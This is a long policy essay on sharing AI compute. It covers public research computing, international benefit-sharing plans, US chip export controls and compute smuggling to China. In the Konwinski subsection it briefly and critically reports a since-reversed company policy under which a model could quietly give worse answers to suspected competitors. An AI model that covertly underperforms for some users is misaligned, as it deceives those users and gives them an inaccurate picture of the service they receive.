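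Customers want reliable products, which gives developers good reason to do such work themselves, but Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Customers cannot easily judge AI risks, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a company that tests for longer may lose the market to a faster rival. Academics have less to lose by publishing bad news. In a small sample of NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 81% of purely academic teams released their code, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the rate for purely industrial teams was 32 percentage points lower.

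The history of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that matches images with text, shows why controlled experiments matter. Researchers at first attributed much of its performance to a particular training method. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, later experiments showed that the method contributed less than researchers had thought, and the correction took three years. Universities with more chips might have found the error sooner.

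But chips alone do not give anyone access to the inner workings of a closed model. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and several leading companies no longer disclose the size of their models or how much data they used to train them. Besiroglu and colleagues want developers to give vetted researchers deeper access than the public gets, and suggest that NAIRR could set common rules for this. They also recommend independent audits.

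Public compute can depend on the companies that researchers want to check. Marciniak argues that universities should be able to test companies' claims without relying on those companies, and that donated cloud credits may steer researchers towards topics that suit a supplier's platform. NAIRR runs this risk because it relies on donations from AI companies. Time on a federal supercomputer is safer because no AI company can withdraw it after an embarrassing result.

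### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more ambitious proposal in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He calls for an open research commons where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute, leading models and engineering support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He wants the best researchers to be able to work at the frontier without joining one of a few secretive companies.

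Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge accepted practice. He also cites an Anthropic policy under which its model could give worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

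The comparison with aviation supports outside scrutiny better than open access, because investigators publish what they learn from crashes but regulators still decide who may build and fly an airliner. Correcting errors also works only if people survive them, a problem Newton raised about engineered pandemics. Konwinski says he does not want openness regardless of the consequences, but he does not explain who would decide what the commons must keep private.

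### Objections to public compute

Public programmes are tiny compared with private ones. The $35 million for NAIRR's operations centre is half a percent of the hardware cost of Colossus, and the entire budget of India's five-year mission is about a sixth of that cost. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies, though he hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas that companies overlook. Small budgets are a more serious problem for building frontier models than for studying them, because a team can study a finished model for a small fraction of what it cost to train, provided the developer gives them access.

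Public money can also go to waste because hardware ages quickly. In Chen and colleagues' data, the typical paper in 2025 used nearly 14 times as much computing capacity as in 2020, so a machine that was average in 2020 would have had about 7% of the average capacity five years later. Renting avoids this problem but can cost more. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. If the machine were worthless after two years, owning it would cost up to $100,000 a year and renting it $130,000, and the owner's spending on electricity and staff could easily cancel out the difference. India leaves the risk of ageing chips with its suppliers, which may charge more in return.

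A third objection is that public compute creates more builders, some of whom may make dangerous models or be careless with them. This is a minor worry at NAIRR's usual scale, because a few GPUs cannot train a frontier model, and anyone who wants to misuse an existing open-weight model can rent that many privately. The worry is greater for India's largest allocation of 4,096 H100s. Running for six months at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-4. Sarvam's models probably used only part of that, and GPT-4 is far from today's frontier, but governments can now give a start-up as much compute as the world's leading developer used for its best model in 2023.

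Governments can attach conditions to the computing they give away. They know who the users are and what they plan to do, which companies renting out chips often do not. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority to work on safety, security and understanding how models work. NAIRR lists such work among its aims, but it also requires results to be open, which could be a problem if a project discovered how to make a model dangerous. India's original budget for its mission gave the "Safe and Trusted AI" programme about 205 million rupees, or 0.2% of the total, and gave compute more than 200 times as much.

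## International plans to share AI and its benefits

India can subsidise compute because it has data centres to rent chips from and more than a billion dollars to spend, but most countries have neither. Benefit sharing means passing AI resources, access or revenue to countries and people that do not build AI. The United Nations, China and the governments that met in New Delhi in February 2026 have all proposed plans for it. So far these plans have produced a scientific panel, a treaty and some training courses, but almost no computing power.

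### What countries and companies could share

A country or company that builds AI can share the resources used to build a model, access to the finished model, or the money earned from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how each would work.

The inputs to AI development are compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Compute is the easiest to share, because a cloud provider can give a foreign university an account and expand it later without shipping anything. But chips are of little use without people who can run them, and those people tend to move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

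Sharing the use of models could mean subsidies, free accounts or lower prices in poor countries. When Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no leading developer adjusted its prices to local incomes. OpenAI has since done something similar in India with ChatGPT Go. People in rich countries can disguise their location to get the lower price, which limits how far a company can cut it.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a country that needs electricity more than chatbots can spend it on electricity. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise a share of any extraordinary profits before they earn them, when the promise costs little. Another would have a public fund buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow as AI companies grew, so it would probably grow when AI was disrupting the most jobs.

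Some developers have already made general promises to share AI's benefits. OpenAI's 2018 charter has "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Neither statement specifies how much will be shared or with whom. OpenAI once had a mechanism for sharing, which capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The non-profit may become very rich, but it is no longer entitled to all returns above a limit.

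### The plans compared

The table compares five plans as they stood in early December 2026.

| Plan | Members | Money | Machines | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI | Meant for all developing countries | Target of $3 billion | No number set | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation (China) | 38 founding members | No figure given | No figure given | A treaty, which China has ratified |
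| New Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations | None | None | Voluntary texts |
| Regional pools (UNDP) | None yet | None | None | A proposal |
| "Equal compute network" (Canada and Britain) | Two donors | $10 million | No figure given | A pledge |

### The United Nations

In September 2024, 39 experts advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Governing AI for Humanity*. They proposed a scientific panel, regular meetings of governments, a network of training centres and a global fund. The fund would collect money and donated compute, and give poorer countries computing time to train and adapt models.

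Governments agreed to the least expensive parts of the plans to share AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The next meeting will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal institute whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the panel.

In New Delhi, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he noted was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $3 billion would rent about 137,000 H100s for a year. That is more than three times what suppliers had committed to India's programme by the end of 2025, but only 0.8% of the world's AI compute. Even if fully funded, the fund would barely change the imbalance between countries, though it could make a great difference to the research groups that received computing time.

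The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, is a broad assessment of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. It treats the divide between countries as a matter of influence over AI as well as access to it. The report notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. It also finds that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English, so a model can be less safe in one country than in another even if both have the same access to it. For example, safeguards designed in California may not detect an East African scam that uses mobile money.

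The panel expects that building advanced AI may take coalitions of countries that pool their money, chips, energy and staff. It says the Global Fund may help, but the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment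 of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed* (2026) counts China as one of the original 29, so the total was then 37, including China. By November the ministry put the number at 38.

WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technology, common technical standards and support for open-source software, as RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) reports. It will be headquartered in Shanghai and operate outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), although Guterres attended the signing.

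China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so and would work to get the organisation running. WAICO is therefore still being set up, and it is too early to judge it by its results.

China's own offers are more specific. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Shared equally among the 130 or so countries in the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, that is seven or eight people per country each year. This would help a ministry with no AI specialists, but a national AI industry needs far more. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that China also offered an AI weather-warning tool to 30 countries. Some training has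 already taken place. The Belt and Road News Network, a Chinese state outlet, reports that China expanded courses for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries in 2026.

Action plans published alongside the Shanghai conference also call for inclusive access to computing power, according to Fudan University (2026). This will be harder for China to provide than courses, software and downloadable models, which cost it much less to share. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, American export rules limit what it can buy, and its own companies want more.

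### New Delhi and the regional pools

The declaration from the New Delhi summit has the widest support of any of these plans, including from the United States and China. It refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encourages access to basic AI resources but is voluntary, so no government has to provide chips or money under it. Leading AI companies made separate commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both could make models more useful in poor countries, but neither makes them cheaper. The largest sums announced around the summit were commercial investments. Microsoft, for example, said it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by 2030, which will add data centres there for customers who can pay.

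UNDP wants neighbouring countries to treat compute, data and basic models as regional public goods. Besides the Southeast Asian research cloud, it suggests that South Asian countries build language models together. Governments that pool resources could also require new data centres to run on renewable power. Pooling would suit these uses because languages such as Bengali and Tamil have speakers in several countries, and a shared machine stands idle less often than a national one. UNDP does not say who would pay or how members would divide the computing time.

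At a UN forum session in June 2025, Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, called for a "Gavi for AI", according to Digital Watch's summary, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Gavi is the alliance that buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries, and Steibel said it accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. In his version, one group would raise and account for the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide who gets it.

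Bulk buying would probably lower the price of compute too, but compute differs from vaccines in two ways. Once a vaccine factory is running, extra doses are cheap to make, so a manufacturer can sell them at a low price in poor countries and still profit. Chips are scarce, so a provider that discounts an hour of compute gives up a sale at full price. A country also has to pay for compute every month, whereas a vaccine can protect someone for years. Current budgets are far below what bulk buying of compute would need. The $10 million Canadian and British pledge announced at the same session would rent about 460 H100s for a year if all of it went on chips.

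### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman's idea of "universal basic compute" would share compute with individuals instead of governments. In a podcast interview in May 2024, he suggested giving everyone a slice of the compute of a future OpenAI model, which he called GPT-7, and wondered whether this might replace a universal basic income. People could use their slice, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research.

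The size of an equal share today depends on four numbers:

tokens per person per day = chips × share used for inference × tokens per chip per day ÷ people

Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Suppose half of it runs finished models and the rest goes to training and research. Suppose also, as in the earlier estimate for a billion users, that everyone uses a 100-billion-parameter model on chips running at a tenth of their peak speed. Each chip then produces about 500 tokens a second, or 43 million a day. Shared equally among 8.3 billion people, the half running finished models would give each person about 45,000 tokens a day, which one H100 produces in a minute and a half.

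| Assumption | Tokens per person per day |
|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 45,000 |
| All AI compute runs models, with none left for training | 89,000 |
| The model uses a trillion parameters per token | 4,500 |
| World compute grows 2.6-fold, as it did in the year to mid-2026 | 116,000 |

An equal share of 45,000 tokens a day is about 33,000 words. A student could have a long tutoring session every day, and a farmer could ask about a sick animal and get help with a loan application, with plenty left over. But the share would cover work by agents only occasionally, because an agent that needs three million tokens for an afternoon's programming would use up 67 days' worth.

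The estimate is probably too low for cheap models. China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, or about 100,000 per person, with roughly a tenth of the world's chips. Many of those tokens were probably input, which chips process much faster than they generate output, and many requests go to models smaller than the one assumed here. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. For the largest frontier models, the trillion-parameter row may be more accurate.

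At $2.50 per chip-hour, the basic share is worth about $23 a year. That is a tenth of the price of ChatGPT Plus, and between 1 and 2% of an average Nigerian income. Many poor people would reasonably sell it. Altman's plan would then work mainly as a cash payment, and the compute would end up with the same companies that use it now. Giving everyone a share would cost about $187 billion a year, close to the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. The $3 billion UN fund could buy shares for 133 million people.

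These plans depend on compute staying scarce enough that a share is worth selling, while becoming abundant enough that a share is useful. If capacity keeps growing several-fold a year, an equal share could soon be enough to run a capable agent. But by then the best agents may use far more tokens, and a person living on a fixed number of tokens would fall behind just as someone living on a fixed number of dollars would.

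### Would rich countries pay?

Some economists would say international plans to share AI are unnecessary because AI is spreading anyway. Prices are falling, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2. Dennis and colleagues accept that market forces may be enough for many uses. But they calculate that in early 2025, reading a million tokens and writing another million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18, about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The same ability now costs much less, but the newest models remain expensive for people on those incomes.

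The record of foreign aid is discouraging. The UN's target is for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of the 31 donors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded it. Voters who worry about their own jobs may be even less willing to pay for people in other countries to use AI.

Self-interest is a better reason for governments to share AI. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. Sharing AI that finds software flaws or detects outbreaks early would likewise protect the donor. It can also win customers for the donor's companies and allies for its foreign policy. So far, though, these motives have not led to much funding. The US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million over almost four years for foreign buyers of American AI.

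Another motive Dennis and colleagues describe is to give other countries less reason to join a dangerous race to build AI. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, a lagging country has a 20% chance of winning, and competing costs it 5. Competing is then worth 15 on average (20% of 100, minus 5), so the leader can persuade it to stay out by promising more than 15% of the prize. If the lagging country thinks the leader has only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the leader must promise more than 30%. If the leader shares technology that raises the other country's chance of winning to 40%, competing becomes worth 35. Sharing money and finished products is therefore better for slowing a race than sharing training methods, and the leader can promise less if a court can enforce the promise than if it depends on goodwill.

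### Safety conditions

Shared AI can reach people who misuse it, and shared compute can increase the number of developers who cut corners to catch up. Either could harm the countries meant to benefit, which often have the fewest resources to deal with a cyberattack or an epidemic.

The risk depends largely on what a donor shares. Internet connections and narrow health tools add little danger. An API is safer to share than downloadable weights, because the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. With cloud compute, unlike donated chips, the provider can check whether a customer appears to be training a large model. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk help and negotiating over the rest.

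Another option under discussion is to make access conditional on safety rules. A country would get models or compute if it adopted common standards, accepted checks and kept dangerous systems from others. The idea follows Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully. It is a mixed precedent, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test showed that a promise without inspection was not enough, and stricter international controls followed. AI is harder to inspect in one respect, since inspectors can look for missing nuclear fuel, while misused software leaves no similar trace. But a cloud provider keeps the machines, so it can cut off access, whereas Canada could not withdraw a reactor it had already supplied.

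### Withdrawal and influence

The donor's power to cut off supply is also what recipients have most reason to fear. A country that runs its tax office or hospitals on donated compute would be in serious trouble if the donor withdrew it, and perhaps worse off than if it had never accepted it. The UN panel describes the withdrawal of compute as a source of coercive power. A donor could threaten to withdraw it to win a vote or a trade concession that has nothing to do with safety.

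Conditional access needs limits on the donor as well as the recipient. An agreement could list the breaches that justify a suspension, require notice, and let an independent body decide whether a breach has occurred. Recipients can protect themselves by using several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model in reserve for essential services. Either backup weakens the safety condition somewhat, because a country with a good alternative has less to lose by breaking the rules.

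Countries can get AI through supply contracts and still have no say in the rules that govern it. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI. WAICO gives its members representation, but its host is one of the two countries that dominate the industry. Some governments care more about starting to use AI than about its rules. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, who said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first need to be able to take part in the AI economy.

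A country can do both without building a frontier model. The UN panel suggests national or regional AI safety institutes, whose staff could test foreign models in local languages and against local kinds of fraud. This costs far less than a training cluster, and a supplier that wants the country's business would have a reason to fix the problems they find. A small country may not be a large enough customer to give suppliers that reason, which is an argument for testing models, as well as buying them, in regional groups.

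## US rules on the export of AI chips

Every international plan to share compute depends partly on the US government, which decides where most AI chips may go. It does this through export controls, which are restrictions on which foreign persons or countries may receive a technology. These controls apply to Nvidia's chips even when TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology to make them.

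The US uses these controls to deny compute to rivals, chiefly China, and to supply it to partners so that they build on American technology. These aims conflict whenever a partner could resell or rent chips to a rival. The Biden administration tried to resolve the conflict with worldwide quotas. The Trump administration replaced the quotas with deals between governments, and in November 2026 it restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies.

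### The Diffusion framework

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a few days before President Biden left office. The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips to anyone in any country, with exceptions that in effect sorted the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Limit on chips |
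|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Brazil | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | Licence normally refused |

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The cap for a middle-group country was 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

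Several exceptions loosened the cap. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using the national quota. A company in a middle-group country that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The largest American cloud companies could put up to 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-group country, as long as they kept at least half of it in the United States.

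The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Sending a closed model's weights abroad would need a licence if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, about four times what India's largest public allocation of chips could perform in six months. Open-weight models were exempt. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model through a chatbot or an API, because the weights stayed on the developer's computers.

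The bureau was concerned that advanced models could help people design weapons, break into computers or watch whole populations, and that Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. But it also accepted that the world would not get AI's full benefits unless foreign organisations could obtain large numbers of chips. Its compromise was to keep the largest training clusters in countries where theft and resale were least likely, and to let smaller numbers of chips go almost anywhere.

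### What the cap meant for India

India's three-year cap of 50,000 H100s would have been about 0.3% of the world's AI compute, though India has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people. xAI's Colossus alone had four times as many chips in March 2025. That July, Elon Musk said its successor, Colossus 2, would start with 550,000 newer chips, each with the computing power of about two and a half H100s. That first batch would equal about 1.4 million H100s, or 28 times India's cap.

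The Indian government's programme alone, with 38,000 chips committed and 20,000 more planned, could have reached the limit. Even if some of those chips were weaker than an H100 and others came in small exempt orders, private Indian companies would have competed for what was left under the limit.

American cloud companies could have built far larger data centres in India than Indian firms could have built under the cap. The framework therefore restricted Indian ownership of compute much more than Indian use of it. Serious training would still have been possible under the cap. If India had put all 50,000 chips in one cluster for six months, they could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the rule's threshold for controlling a model.

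### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers and would push customers towards competitors. Microsoft, which could have qualified for the cloud exception, warned that capped countries would turn to China. They were unlikely to do so at first, because Chinese chips were in short supply. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, mostly for use in China.

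Allies had a different complaint, that only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. A company in Germany could import chips freely, while one in Poland faced a national cap. The European Commission objected that the EU was a market for American companies and no threat to American security. Anthropic supported the framework but wanted a lower limit on small orders, so that smugglers could not split up large ones.

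The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected to the paperwork and to the damage from treating dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that no detailed replacement existed at that point. Because the caps never applied, nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling or driven buyers to China.

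### Deals instead of quotas

The same week, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and the rest for American firms building there. G42 did not get approval to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips until November 2025. Humain, a Saudi state company, received approval for the same number. Each company's allowance is equivalent to at least 85,000 H100s, more than the basic Diffusion cap for a whole country.

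For other partners, Trump ordered an American AI exports programme in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and loans. The order does not entitle any country to chips, and the packages must still comply with export controls. This approach favours countries that can offer money and energy, such as the Gulf states, over countries that need chips but can offer neither.

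Policy on China changed several times in the same period. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier controls, and in July it allowed sales again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain more powerful chips with case-by-case review. This made it possible to approve sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has better memory.

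The conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) protect American customers as well as American security. An exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not use factory capacity needed for American orders. The Chinese buyer must show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. If China's access to compute is the main danger, allowing these sales is hard to reconcile with the earlier caps on Poland.

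### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a company in Beijing.

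The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this route. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the centre will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Embargoed countries include China, but also some of the world's poorest, such as Haiti and South Sudan.

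"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H100s, or roughly four of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that already has its chips also needs a licence before it starts serving such customers above the limit. If it was already serving them above the limit before the rule, it has until 17 February 2027 to get the licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of those older arrangements are open to challenge.

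The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of resale. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limit on remote access, so a Chinese retailer can still rent chips abroad to recommend products.

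A small buyer in Brazil may be worse off than under the Diffusion framework. The November rule formally abolishes that framework and several of its exceptions. Of the three exceptions the framework introduced, Morrison Foerster lists only the one for manufacturing as surviving. A Brazilian university that could have imported a few hundred H100s without a licence under the framework may now have to apply for one. A university in India faces neither a cap nor the new licence requirement.

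The rule restricts the remote use of chips but has little effect on the remote use of models. It removes the Diffusion framework's control on model weights. Wiley Rein adds that the Commerce Department has long held that a foreigner's use of software on an American server is not an export if the software isn't downloaded, and that the new rule narrows but does not overturn this position. A company using a model through an API does use computing power, but it would need about 33 billion tokens a day to occupy 758 H100s, on the assumptions behind the earlier estimate for a billion users. The US order that cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a separate measure aimed at a model.

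### Has the US kept compute from China?

China has far less AI compute than the United States, and its developers have felt the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. The whole gap in compute can't be attributed to the export controls, though, because American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones without them.

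Smuggling weakens the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip used by xAI's Colossus data center, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100s.

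Part of their evidence comes from customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so China counts a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports shipping to China. These figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but Nanos and his co-authors found that servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI hardware.

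They call these public records infallible, which is too strong. Trade figures often disagree, and an average price cannot show which chip is in a box or whether its seller had a licence. The sharp rise in prices also came in 2026, when the January rule made some sales to China possible. Lawful sales are unlikely to explain all of the rise, because those chips must be tested in the United States. Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips. If so, licences for five other countries will not cover the main smuggling route.

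Nvidia reportedly moved to limit renting by Chinese customers before the government did. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the company demanded that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider could meet this demand and still earn nearly half its revenue from Chinese customers. The November rule is stricter because it limits the amount of compute, however much the provider earns elsewhere.

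The limit should make it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips abroad, but 758 H100s could still complete the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's main model at the end of 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Chinese companies may now train models at home and run them abroad, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. That would make sense, because a company can answer customers' requests from many small, unconnected sites, while training needs chips that work together. Another gap is that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

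In *Cut Off*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht estimates that developers such as DeepSeek are six to nine months behind the frontier. He attributes part of their success to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which chip controls do little to stop. A lag of some months could be valuable if defenders use the time to repair software. But the lag is much smaller than the gap in compute would suggest, and nobody can observe how large it would be if these developers had been free to buy any chip.

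### Has it supplied partners?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to promoting the global adoption of American technology as well as protecting it. The Gulf approvals show that the government can supply very large numbers of chips when it wants to. But approved chips may not yet be running in a data centre, and chips that an American company installs in Abu Dhabi may mostly serve customers elsewhere. Good evidence on supply would include how many chips partners have received, who controls them and what share of the computing time goes to local users.

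The first effects of the November rule in Southeast Asia went against this aim. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four countries there that now need licences, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver existing orders, and that banks had suspended loans for data centres. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, four times the target for the UN's Global Fund. Some of that business would have served Chinese companies, which the rule is meant to prevent. Some orders may resume once licences arrive, but until then a Malaysian firm with no Chinese customers also has to wait.

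The exemption for American companies lets supply continue while keeping the chips under the control of companies the government can regulate. That may be enough for a Thai hospital that only wants to use a model, but it does not help a Thai company that wants its own data centre. The exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage over local competitors that is unrelated to price or quality.

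### Sites and energy in exchange for access

Leicht expects access to the best models to narrow as well. He argues that developers will hold back dangerous abilities, that they lack the chips to serve everyone, and that the US government will use its influence over releases for its own ends. He proposes that American allies offer what developers and cloud companies need, such as sites and cheap energy for data centres, in return for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models.

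He thinks such contracts would hold for two reasons. A company that broke its promise could lose the electricity supply to a data centre it had paid for. If Washington tried to restrict access, it would face angry American companies that wanted to keep the revenue from their investments abroad.

A host country's threat to cut the power is credible against a company, at least while the chips are new. If the $7 billion of hardware in a site like Colossus lost its value evenly over five years, the company would have $4.2 billion at stake after two years and $1.4 billion after four. The company could also ship some chips elsewhere. The host would keep its leverage only if the company went on investing. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the host, since local customers and workers depend on the site, and it would not give the host a copy of the model.

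The guarantee is much weaker against the US government. A private contract cannot override American export law, and a company that stopped service because the law required it would normally have a defence against a claim for breach. The government can also change the law quickly. The November rule took effect three days after its release, with public comments to follow. Even if a US president signed the guarantee, a later president could withdraw from it or Congress could pass a law against it.

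The United States could promise allies compensation if it cut off their access. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after a change in the law broke contracts in which the government had accepted that risk. A similar promise would make a cut-off more expensive, but money would not restore an AI service that an ally's hospitals or cyber defenders relied on.

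The lobbying argument is better, though companies and host countries want different things. An American company can serve Japanese customers from a data centre in Malaysia, so it may accept a rule that lets the site keep running while Malaysians lose access to the newest model. The November rule divides their interests in this way by sparing companies with American headquarters and requiring licences for Malaysian ones, although Malaysia has become one of the region's main sites for data centres. The UAE did better by offering land, energy and money on a scale few countries can match, but its imports still depend on American licences.

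Leicht acknowledges much of this. He expects Washington to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, as it has done with intelligence and trade, and he wants countries to keep some ability to build AI themselves. The exchange he proposes therefore protects an ally better from a supplier that prefers to sell scarce compute to others than from a government that orders the supplier to stop. An ally could strengthen the deal by reserving part of the site's computing power for itself, so that it could run an open-weight model there if it lost access to the newest model.

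## Models that anyone can download

An ally that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model in reserve can go on using it whatever the developer or the US government later decides. By late 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on a general measure of ability, and open models were further behind on hacking. The leading open models were also so large that few people could run them on their own hardware.

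### What a download allows and what it gives up

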